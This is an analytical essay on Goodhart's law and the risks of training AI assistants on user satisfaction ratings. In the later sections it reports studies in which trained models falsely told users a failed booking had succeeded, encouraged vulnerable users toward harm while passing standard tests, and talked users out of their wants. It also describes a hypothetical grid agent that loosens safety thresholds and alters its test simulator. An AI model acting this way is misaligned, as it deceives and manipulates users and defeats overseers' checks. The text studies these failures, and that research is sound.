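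In an empirical companion paper, Bond and Lang (2018) re-examined nine well-known lines of research, including work on marriage, children, disability and the Easterlin paradox. None of the findings held without an assumption about how happiness is distributed. Where the data allowed, they also tested whether different groups used the answer categories in the same way, and every time they found that the groups did not. The test needs more than three answer categories, so on a three-category scale, men who seem happier than women may just have lower standards for saying "very happy".

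An AI company that compares two versions of an assistant has an advantage over most of this research because it can assign users at random, so the two groups should start out using the scale in the same way. But if one version delights some users and leaves others lonelier, the spread of answers will differ between the groups, and which version has the higher average may depend on the size of the numerical gaps the company puts between answers.

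The objection is mathematically correct, but it allows for some very strange scales. *A Happy Probability* (2024) suggests that researchers should examine how close people come to using equal steps between points on a scale, since people's answers could be useful without being exact.

### What the answers predict

The best evidence that people rate their satisfaction fairly accurately is what they do next. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, Britain and Australia, with the German data covering over thirty years. Each year people rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job and health. The study then checked who had moved house, separated, changed jobs or gone to hospital by the following year.

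In all three countries, people who gave lower ratings were more likely to leave. In nine of twelve comparisons, a single satisfaction rating predicted exits better than a set of facts about income, education, family and employment, although several of the margins were tiny. Each step down the scale added a roughly similar amount to the chance of leaving. The link between ratings and exits also held when the researchers compared the same people across different years.

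Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, reject the conclusion that people therefore have a reliable numerical scale of feeling. They point out that the number of Beach Boys records someone has bought would probably predict arthritis, because both go with age, but it doesn't measure health. The comparison is a little unfair, since a question about job satisfaction is at least about the job that people later leave. But they are right that prediction alone can't show that each step on the scale is an equal step in feeling. A straight-line relationship between ratings and quitting shows this only if the chance of quitting rises evenly with unhappiness. Comparing Nadia with herself also doesn't show whether her 7 stands for the same level of satisfaction as anyone else's.

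Kaiser and Oswald tested satisfaction ratings against decisions to leave and visits to hospital, so they showed that the ratings reflect trouble that people notice or that sends them to a doctor. These tests don't settle whether contented people can be worse off. Jayamma stayed at the kiln and did not complain. Someone who has stopped imagining anything better gives a decent rating and stays put, so the rating predicts their behaviour correctly even if they are badly off.

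Within those limits, satisfaction measures are useful. People who report being happy smile more, sleep better and are less likely to kill themselves, according to Frey and Stutzer, and their friends and spouses also rate them as happy. The questions cost little to ask, and the answers reflect unpaid parts of life that national income leaves out. They can also reflect the value of agency. In *The Use of Happiness Research for Public Policy*, Frey and Stutzer (2011) report that people are more satisfied in Swiss cantons where citizens have more power to propose and vote on laws. Comparing citizens with resident foreigners, who live under the same policies but can't vote, they conclude that people value participation itself, separately from its results. Surveys can also reveal bad choices, since people tend to overestimate how much satisfaction possessions will bring and underestimate how much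 time with friends will bring.

### When the score becomes the goal

Frey and Stutzer support national happiness surveys and signed a public call for them, but they oppose a government setting out to maximise the result. Politicians mainly want to win elections, so a government that voters judge by a happiness index has a reason to manipulate it. Officials could argue, for example, that a drought or a foreign recession had unfairly lowered the figure and that they should correct for it, much as many governments correct inflation figures for external price shocks.

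Respondents could distort the index too. People have little reason to misreport their happiness when nothing depends on their answers, but once the index drives policy, someone who wants a different government can report being miserable. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, conclude that because both governments and respondents could distort the index, nobody could trust it to reflect people's true happiness once it had become a policy goal. Distortion by governments seems the stronger reason, because a government that controls the method can move the whole figure, while one voter's answer hardly affects a national average, so few people would gain much by lying.

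A company that trains an assistant on its users' ratings is in a similar position to that government. It decides what to ask and when, and it benefits when the ratings go up, so it might raise them by asking Nadia just after she presses send instead of a month later.

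## When does pushing a good measure further do harm?

Asking Nadia for a rating at her moment of relief is a simple case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart for a 1975 remark about using statistics for control. The best-known wording, by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is too sweeping: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Training assistants on human ratings did make them more helpful, so a system can optimise a measure a good deal before the measure fails, and under some conditions optimising it does no harm however far the system goes.

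### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several often operate at once.

Regressional failure can happen whenever ratings contain random error. Suppose the rating of each reply is its real benefit to Nadia plus a random error, that both follow bell curves, and that errors vary as much as benefits do. A reply that scores 4 points above average is then only about 2 points better than average, because many high scores are partly due to luck. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but it causes disappointment more than harm, since the top-scoring reply is still the best choice given the ratings. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as apparently the easiest form to overcome, because anyone who knows how noisy the ratings are can discount them.

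Extremal failure happens when a system pushes a measure beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. Suppose the true benefit of getting r reassuring messages a week is r − r²/20 points of wellbeing. Researchers who study people getting up to two messages a week will find that each one adds about one point, because the curve is almost straight over that range. An assistant that extrapolates from this finding will keep sending more, but the benefit peaks at ten messages a week, falls to zero at twenty, and is negative after that. In this example the same formula holds throughout, and the researchers saw only a small part of its range. Sometimes the relationship itself changes suddenly, which is harder to anticipate than noise. For example, less anxiety usually means a better week among people who go out and see others, but someone who reports no anxiety at all may have stopped going out.

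Causal failure arises when a system acts on the world instead of choosing among things that already exist. A good friendship leaves Nadia calm, and being calm raises her mood rating, so the rating is evidence about the friendship. If the assistant learns to calm her directly, with a soothing message every evening, her rating will stay high even when the friendship is in trouble. She may be no worse off for the message, and calm is worth something, but the rating is no longer evidence about the friendship.

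In adversarial failure, other people exploit the measure for their own ends. If an assistant recommended dating apps by how content their users said they were, an app could ask for ratings only after a good first date. Politicians who manage a national happiness index could exploit it too. Manheim and Garrabrant also discuss "cobra effects", named after a story, perhaps untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

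*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the classification's adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that regressional failure doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection matters for Nadia. Simple noise can waste an assistant's effort, but it gives no reason to expect that more effort will make her life worse unless something else also goes wrong.

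### When the measure leaves something out

Pushing a measure further can do harm when it covers only part of what a person cares about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so she can't have unlimited amounts of everything. A machine receives a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to increase that proxy.

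They prove that if the machine ever settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy doesn't name will have reached its lowest possible level. If one of those attributes were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it a little, spend the freed resources on something the proxy does name, and score higher, so it would not have settled yet. The machine reduces the unnamed attributes only because they are the only remaining source of resources.

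In an invented example, someone like Nadia has 10 units of time and energy to divide between comfort, c, and challenge, h. Her wellbeing is √c + √h, so each extra unit of either helps less than the one before. The assistant's proxy is √c, because her ratings reflect only comfort.

| Comfort (c) | Challenge (h) | Proxy (√c) | Wellbeing (√c + √h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
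| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

At first the assistant helps Nadia, because she had too little comfort and could spare some challenge. Her wellbeing peaks at c = 5 and falls back to its starting level by c = 8. The last unit of comfort raises the proxy by 0.16 and lowers her wellbeing by 0.84. A developer who watched only the proxy would see it rise throughout, a little more slowly with each unit, and couldn't tell from it when the assistant began to do harm.

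The harm depends on comfort and challenge competing for the same 10 units, which they often don't. If Nadia has toothache, a dentist might raise her comfort from 2 to 9 and leave her challenge at 8. Her wellbeing then goes from 4.24 to 5.83, and an assistant that maximised √c by booking dentists would only help her. People who think nearly all friction is drudgery are in effect claiming that most gains in comfort are like this one.

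Even when comfort and challenge compete, the result depends on how much challenge matters to her. If it counts for a tenth as much as comfort, her wellbeing is √c + 0.1√h, and pushing comfort all the way to 10 raises it from 1.70 to 3.16. That push leaves her worse off than at the start only if challenge counts for more than about 0.62 times as much as comfort. The survey respondents who ranked the enjoyment of challenge last might give it less weight than that, unless h also stands for what challenge produces.

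Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give two conditions under which the harm has no limit. First, roughly, any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or bad overall, which tends to be true when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one unnamed attribute must be able to fall very low. In the invented example, Nadia's challenge can't go below zero, so her wellbeing never drops below 3.16. When both conditions hold, the harm eventually grows without limit whichever attributes are named, as long as at least one is missing.

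Even a proxy that includes everything people care about can still do harm if it also rewards a means to an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a case in which even a small reward for an intermediate step makes it optimal to stay at that step. Suppose an assistant earns 100 points when Nadia mends a quarrel with her friend, and they quarrel only once every 1,000 days. It also earns 1 point for each day she rehearses the phone call with it, until she makes the call. An assistant that gets her to phone at once averages about 0.1 points a day, while one that keeps her rehearsing forever averages 1.

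### Why rare, large errors matter

A measure that leaves nothing out can also fail if its errors are occasionally enormous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. They ask whether a higher M still goes with a higher G among the options with the highest M. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation is near zero, so that further optimisation is useless, and strong if it is negative, so that further optimisation does harm.

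Whether pushing a good measure further does harm depends on how quickly its errors become rarer as they get larger (the tail of the error). Very large errors almost never happen if errors follow a bell curve, but under a power law they are uncommon but not negligible, because each doubling in size only divides their frequency by the same factor.

Suppose an assistant drafts 10,000 replies whose real benefits are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Ratings are usually right to within a point, but one draft in a thousand happens to contain a compliment that adds 50 points to its score. The ten drafts with the compliment will score highest, but their average benefit is about 5, no better than a draft picked at random. Picking at random from the thousand highest-scoring drafts would give an average benefit above 9.

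How far a measure can be pushed depends heavily on whether its errors have thin or heavy tails. Suppose the measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal, which would be excellent for any measure of wellbeing. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough formula for bell-curve errors, the measure stays informative until the system is choosing about the best option in 50 billion. With heavy-tailed errors, their rule of thumb is that choosing more narrowly than the top 14%, such as by sending the best of eight drafts, can already be counterproductive. Choosing the top 1% safely would then require a correlation of about 0.99995.

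Among replies with high scores, the better ones can score lower on average. Suppose errors follow a power law, with their frequency falling as the fourth power of their size. Replies with a real benefit of 1 need an error of at least 9 to score 10 or more, and those that do average 14.5. Replies with no benefit need an error of at least 10, and those that reach the same threshold average 15. Under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further it tends to exceed that minimum.

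In that setting, where benefit can only vary between fixed limits, the average benefit of the chosen replies first rises, then falls back to what random choice would give. So even a strong Goodhart's law may only erase the earlier gains. Heavy tails can also help. If a few replies change someone's life and the errors in ratings are modest by comparison, those replies will get most of the highest scores, and the measure will become a better guide to benefit as the system pushes harder.

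All this assumes that errors are independent of benefits, which is doubtful for flattery. A compliment probably inflates a rating most when the honest answer is unwelcome, and that may be when Nadia most needs the honest answer. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if errors have the heaviest tails where outcomes are worst, the expected value of the goal can fall without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption in two cases and redefine the terms by what happens to the goal itself.

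| Form | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Not used | The measure stops being informative, but the goal still rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Among top scorers, measure and goal are almost uncorrelated | The goal stays below its maximum |
| Strong | Among top scorers, a higher measure goes with a lower goal | The goal falls to its minimum |

When errors and benefits both follow bell curves, and benefits vary more than errors, the law stays benign even if the two are related. In the other case, the error is heavy-tailed, the goal is thin-tailed, and the largest errors go with the smallest benefits. The goal then falls towards its minimum, and surprisingly it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Doubling the score that a reply must reach cuts the expected benefit to a quarter for one such tail, and to a sixteenth for a lighter one. To predict the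 damage, a developer would therefore need to know both whether an assistant's ratings have heavy-tailed errors and whether the replies that fool raters most are the ones that serve them worst. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications.

A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrates how large the loss could be. They generated 100,000 recommendation algorithms for an imaginary user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen, and scored them with a measure that underestimated this drift. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction, but the algorithm it ranked highest delivered less than 2% of the satisfaction that the best one did. They present this as suggestive rather than compelling evidence, and the result depends on the system changing the user's tastes.

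### Why a more capable system can be more dangerous

If searching too hard causes harm, a system that searches better should be more dangerous with the same proxy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a version of this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* for objectives that score only outcomes, not how the system brought them about.

They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary score would rearrange the whole world to suit that score, and the result would almost certainly be terrible for people. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set somewhere between these two. They then ask how much information about people's real preferences a proxy must contain to keep an extremely capable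 system above the threshold. The answer is at least

(1/p) × D.

Here D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, and p is the chance that a capable system could bring about the most attainable outcome. The proxy has to identify many safe outcomes, because any one of them may turn out to be impossible. If D is 4 bits and p is one in a billion, the proxy must contain at least 4 billion bits. A rater's choice between two replies conveys at most one bit, so raters would have to make at least 4 billion choices.

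Their own example is a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It also alters the simulator that tests its code. Engineers could forbid both changes once they knew about them, but a capable enough agent has too many other options for anyone to list in advance.

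The proof makes strong assumptions: the designers fix the objective before the system learns about the world and never correct it, and the system knows its environment and finds the best possible plan. The least realistic assumption seems to be that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Someone who learns that Nadia hates being lonely in London can guess that she would hate it in Leeds, and preference models rely on regularities like this. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value, but the value of one group still reveals nothing about the value of another. The theorem therefore explains how a competent system can cause a disaster by pursuing a crude objective, but it does not give a realistic estimate of how much feedback an assistant needs.

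A companion result, Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. For any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy containing that much and a moderate level of optimisation pressure that together do better than acting in ignorance, provided that ordinary courses of action differ in how good they are. Light pressure keeps a system close to ordinary behaviour, where even a crude proxy can help separate better actions from worse ones, while heavy pressure pushes it towards strange outcomes about which the proxy contains no information. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model limits the pressure, as does stopping training early. But the theorem proves only that a good level exists. In Nadia's case it was c = 5, which a developer could not have worked out from her ratings.

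### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a service that recommends content. Its designers can measure advertising revenue easily and "meaningful interactions" with some difficulty, but they can hardly measure the community's wellbeing at all. If they optimise only the two attributes they can measure, total value rises for a while and then falls.

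Facebook tried something similar. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) announced that the News Feed, the scroll of posts that users see first, would prioritise posts that spark conversations and meaningful interactions. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said its services should be "good for people's well-being" as well as fun (Fortune, 2018). He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with each other, and expected users to spend less time on the site.

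Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported from internal documents that the company was also motivated by declines in comments, likes and reshares during 2017. Facebook's internal score gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and thirty for a significant comment, then adjusted for how well the people knew each other. Before those adjustments, an argument with ten significant comments was worth more than 250 likes.

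The change worked by the company's own measures. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, the drop in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But company researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had pushed its posts from 50% negative to 80%. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. BuzzFeed had lost traffic, so he had an interest in complaining, but Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously. Manheim and Garrabrant would call much of this adversarial failure, because outsiders learned what the formula rewarded and supplied it.

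Facebook surveyed its users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many said that the quality of their feeds had declined. This counts in favour of asking people directly about satisfaction, since the surveys revealed a problem that the interaction score had missed. But the change also increased friction, by exposing users to more hostility of a kind that few people value. The episode is therefore good evidence that optimisation can pull a measure away from wellbeing, but not that people lose anything when a system makes their lives smoother. The documents also describe only the tone of posts and the quality of feeds, not how users' lives went overall.

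Facebook disputed the account. Its spokesman Andy Stone said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to deal with such exploits. Clegg (2021) wrote in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* that the newspaper's series contained "deliberate mischaracterizations" and attributed false motives to the company's leaders. Stone's point is fair, but it doesn't address whether the formula made political posts angrier than they would otherwise have been.

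Facebook changed the formula in stages. In spring 2020 it stopped giving civic and health posts a boost for being likely to spread through long chains of reshares. When staff proposed extending this to other topics, Zuckerberg was willing to test the change but not to launch it if it lowered the meaningful social interactions score by much, according to an internal memo. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Users can now also influence the ranking by clicking "Show less", which temporarily lowers the score of a post and others like it, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*.

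The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* reported that from 2017 Facebook's algorithm counted emoji reactions, including the angry face, as five times more valuable than likes. The Cato Institute replied that "love" got the same weight and that people used it 25 to 30 times as often as the angry face, so the formula promoted far more affection than anger. That is a good answer to the charge that Facebook set out to reward rage, but it doesn't show that the angry reactions did no damage. Nieman Lab (2021) reported that when Facebook cut their weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were just as active as before.

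## What if the system raises satisfaction by changing what people want?

So far, Nadia's wants have mostly stayed the same while an assistant served them well or badly. But a system rewarded for her satisfaction could also raise it by changing what she wants.

Suppose a woman's satisfaction with her friendships is the closeness she has minus the closeness she hopes for. She has 5 points and hopes for 8, so her satisfaction is −3. Her assistant has 6 units of effort to use. Raising the closeness she has by one point takes 3 units, because someone has to patch up quarrels and return calls. Lowering the closeness she hopes for by one point takes 1 unit, because it requires only a few remarks about how busy everyone is at her age.

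| How the assistant spends its 6 units | Has | Hopes for | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| All on her friendships | 7 | 8 | −1 |
| Half on each | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| All on her hopes | 5 | 2 | +3 |

Suppose an assistant can raise a woman's satisfaction score by 2 points if it helps her improve her friendships, or by 6 points if it lowers her hopes for them. An assistant that maximises the score will lower her hopes and leave her friendships as they are. It would do the same if lowering her hopes had only a slight advantage.

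Hoping for less is sometimes wise. If Nadia's friend has moved abroad and stopped writing, it is kind to help her accept it. But the assistant compares only how hard each option is, so it would make the same choice if the friendship merely needed more work. The result would look like the adaptive preferences that Sen and Elster described, except that a system would have produced them because they raise its score. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that a system can become very good at satisfying "wants it helps to induce, intensify, or narrow", so people's choices stop being independent evidence of what is good for them.

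The prices in this example are invented, and real people may be much harder to talk out of their hopes.

### A model in which wants can change

Most methods for training AI on human preferences assume that the preferences stay fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. They start from a standard model of decision-making, in which the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, the state changes, and a reward function scores the step. They then add a second variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, which includes anything that affects how the person judges things. The system's action now influences both:

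T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

is the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same person can score the same step differently before and after a change of mind. The mathematics doesn't determine whose scores to add up.

In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob would at first score this at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further showing at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, the total breaks even after two steps and is positive after three. A system that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, as he feels it at each step, will therefore convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

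Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned system should maximise.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards converting Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person's as it would have developed without the system | Can't help anyone develop better than that, and may still cause unwanted influence |
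| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how their wants develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, with no regard for later steps | Makes the system less capable and can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | That of one version of the person, which the designers declare correct | Designers must decide which version is correct |
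| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

Ordinary RLHF resembles the final-reward objective because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

Sticking to a person's original wishes can also leave them worse off, although it seems safer. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

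ParetoUD, their own proposal, allows a system to act only if every version of the person it could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one for which no alternative would be rated higher by one version without being rated lower by another. This protects Bob, but it would also forbid a great deal of useful help, because a single dissenting version is enough to block it.

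They also prove a result about planning ahead. Suppose a person can be in only two states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the best long-run average satisfaction in the second state is clearly higher than the system could achieve without changing the person, a system that maximises real-time satisfaction and plans far enough ahead will make the change. Any satisfaction lost in making the change is lost once, while the gain recurs at every later step. This complicates OpenAI's promise, after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Planning further ahead discourages clickbait, which users come to resent, and that was one reason YouTube explored it. But it also gives a system more reason to lower Nadia's hopes, since she would be easier to please for years afterwards.

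These toy examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. They also assume that the system knows everything about the person's preferences and how they change, so more data about Nadia wouldn't remove the difficulty. Better mathematics wouldn't remove it either. If Bob were six years old and the example involved green vegetables instead of conspiracy theories, the numbers could be exactly the same, but most parents would approve of the influence.

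### Training on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether training finds such strategies. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, talk to users played by other language models. The simulated users rated the conversations, and the researchers trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely, repeating the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

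In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by things like drugs or violence. When users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them within a few rounds. The researchers then made only 2% of the users respond this way and gave them backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage that 2% and kept giving the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, presumably because they included no users like the vulnerable ones.

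Another setting is closer to Nadia's lowered hopes. Users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed, and they gave poor ratings when told about the error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through. The researchers then had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the model started trying to talk users out of wanting the trip, for example by asking whether they were sure they wanted to go to New York in such weather.

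Filtering reduced harmful behaviour in several settings. Mixing in ordinary safety data reduced it much less, even when that data made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. But adding the safety data improved the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

This is an older result with small models, although Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in a model about three times larger. More importantly, the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them easy to exploit. They concede that one of their four settings is unrealistic, the one in which users ask for advice about a risky act. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, but this was too unstable to make the models noticeably worse, so the experiments don't test the theorem about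 planning ahead. The experiments show that training teaches models to exploit people who reward this kind of treatment, but they don't measure how many such people there are.

In later work with real users, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart emoji, then added that prediction to an assistant's reward. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version most heavily optimised for hearts got 28% more of them. Hearts are rare, so this amounts to about three more per 10,000 messages. That version's helpfulness score fell by 16%. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and the model began saying goodbye too early. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%.

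The heart-seeking versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Losing some of them probably did no harm, since the count included routine offers of further help. But it would also have included a question about what Nadia most wants her friend to understand. Han and colleagues did not measure whether users' wants changed.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, also used simulated audiences to train two small models to win over customers, voters and social media readers. Harmful content such as misleading sales pitches or disinformation increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, though often from a low base. One model's share of misleading pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, while its disinformation on social media fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Real people shown pairs of product descriptions preferred the trained model's version 56% of the time. So what a model learns from simulated people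 can work on real ones, which makes Williams and colleagues' results somewhat more credible. But this doesn't show that a model can change what people want out of life.

### When the measure becomes the person's own goal

People can also change their own wants to match a measure, without any system trying to persuade them. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a relative who had looked forward to a long European holiday of museums, operas and dinners with two old friends. The friends wore Fitbits, which count steps. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily goal. Nguyen doubts that they ever consciously decided to care so much about steps.

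Value capture happens when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number, and the simplified version comes to dominate their decisions. Nguyen's other examples include likes on Twitter, grade averages and school rankings. Clear numbers have an advantage over vague values, both when people reason privately and when they have to justify a choice to someone else.

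Suppose Nadia's assistant shows her a daily calm score. At first she finds it mildly interesting, but after a year she doesn't answer her friend's calls on days when the score is high. In the earlier examples, the proxy stopped tracking her goal, but here the proxy has become her goal, so she would agree with the developers that the assistant is working well. A desire theorist who counts only her present desires would struggle to say what she has lost.

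Nguyen argues that people whose values have been captured have handed over the work of deciding what those values mean in practice. People normally adjust their values in light of experience, but these people take them "off the rack". According to Ohio State University's *Department Colloquium Professor C. Thi Nguyen*, the metrics they adopt also usually serve the interests of an outside institution.

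Ready-made goals still suit many people well enough, though. Someone who hardly ever walks may be better off with a step goal than with a subtle personal idea of fitness that never gets them out of the house. The friends on holiday went wrong by following the number when it no longer made sense, since they could have seen an opera and a friend wanted their company.

### Teachers, friends and therapists do it too

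One objection is that changing what people want is a large part of what good teachers, friends and therapists do. A pupil who finds poetry dull may come to love it, and nobody thinks the teacher has wronged her. Carroll and colleagues agree that influencing people may be the purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. Kanwal and Tran (2026) go further in *Constructive Alignment*, arguing that people form preferences through dealing with other people and with tools, so it isn't realistic to aim for an AI system that leaves preferences untouched. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* adds that systems can also do wrong by preventing a legitimate change.

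Some influence is inevitable, but that doesn't make all influence equally acceptable. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends "nudges", which steer people by the way they present a choice, partly by arguing that every choice has to be presented somehow. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, replies that urban planning isn't inevitable just because people live in cities, since many old cities took shape without a planner. In the same way, every choice has a setting, but nobody has to design that setting to steer people.

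We therefore need a way to tell good changes from bad ones. Four common tests are whether the person consented to the change, could reflect on the reasons for it, could reverse it, and endorses it. The table applies these tests to some simple cases.

| Case | Consented beforehand | Could weigh the reasons | Could go back | Approves afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adult takes piano lessons and comes to love Bach | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
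| Parents teach a small child to share | No | Partly | Hardly | Usually |
| Friends nag a reluctant smoker into quitting | No | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| A system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist | No | Hardly | Only if he wanted to | Yes |
| An assistant lowers Nadia's hopes | No | Partly | Only if she wanted to | Yes |

Approval afterwards isn't enough, since Bob and Nadia both give it. But Kanwal and Tran's test of "reflective endorsement" uses only the person's final preferences, so they have to rely on their other constraints to protect Bob.

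Requiring consent would protect both of them, but it would also rule out teaching the child and nagging the smoker. Consent can also be hard to interpret. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction. If the assistant soothed her worries about her health in the months between, it helped produce the second request. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) suggests the better question of how people would want their preferences to be changed. Nadia can't know at twenty what she will want at forty, but she can say she is happy for people to argue with her and doesn't want anyone to wear her down.

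The test of reflection fits the common idea that manipulation bypasses a person's judgment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, applies a version of this test, under which an AI does not distort someone's values if it helps them put into words what they already cared about or corrects a factual mistake on which a value rested. The test works well for lies but less well for true remarks that a system has selected for their effect. Everyone Nadia's age may really be busy, but however long she thinks about that, she won't learn why the assistant keeps bringing it up. Asking the assistant for its reasons may not help either. When Williams and colleagues let their trained models reason in private before replying, that reasoning almost always presented harmful replies as good for the user.

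Requiring every change to be reversible is too strict, because it would rule out learning to read, which nobody can undo. It can also be too weak, because Bob is free to stop watching the videos but no longer wants to. The chance to stop matters most while preferences are still changing, so Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed otherwise. They admit that comparing with no intervention at all works badly for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction.

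Requiring approval both before and after the change does better than any of these alone. The pianist passes, while Bob, Nadia and the unhappy poet fail. But the smoker also fails, although most people would say her friends did her a favour. To allow her case, someone has to decide that her later judgment is better than her earlier one. That may be easy with smoking, because the facts about health support her later judgment. It is much harder when a person's values themselves change, because, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out, the new preferences may be no better informed than the old ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) concludes that developers need to know why a preference changed before they decide whether an AI should follow it.

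We should be suspicious when a person's wants changed because the change benefited whoever brought it about, whether or not it was good for the person. A teacher whose salary depended on pupils' contentment would have a reason to talk them out of difficult ambitions, and a system that maximises satisfaction is always in that position. A good therapist might also help Nadia accept that a friendship is over, but would have advised her differently if the friend had been hoping she would call.

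## What does difficulty contribute to skill and meaning?

An assistant could deprive Nadia of something by doing the hard parts for her, even if it didn't change what she wants. The psychologists Emily Zohar, Paul Bloom and Michael Inzlicht argue in *Against frictionless AI*, a short commentary from February 2026, that people learn by struggling with things and find their work more meaningful when it takes effort. The commentary reports no new experiment. They also think that effort is a habit, and that as people's own attempts come to look feeble next to a machine's, they try less and then depend on the machine more.

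Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht argue that the benefits of friction follow an inverted U, so a moderate amount helps and a large amount overwhelms. They make this argument in reply to an objection they raise themselves, that washing machines and spellcheckers also removed effort and hardly anyone wants it back. Washing machines took away tedious work that taught people very little, whereas AI takes over intellectual work and can remove nearly all the effort in it.

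That answer is only partly convincing, because calculators also took over intellectual work, and most adults are better off with them. The commentary allows for this by saying that people who have already built their skills can use AI as a supplement, while younger people risk never building them.

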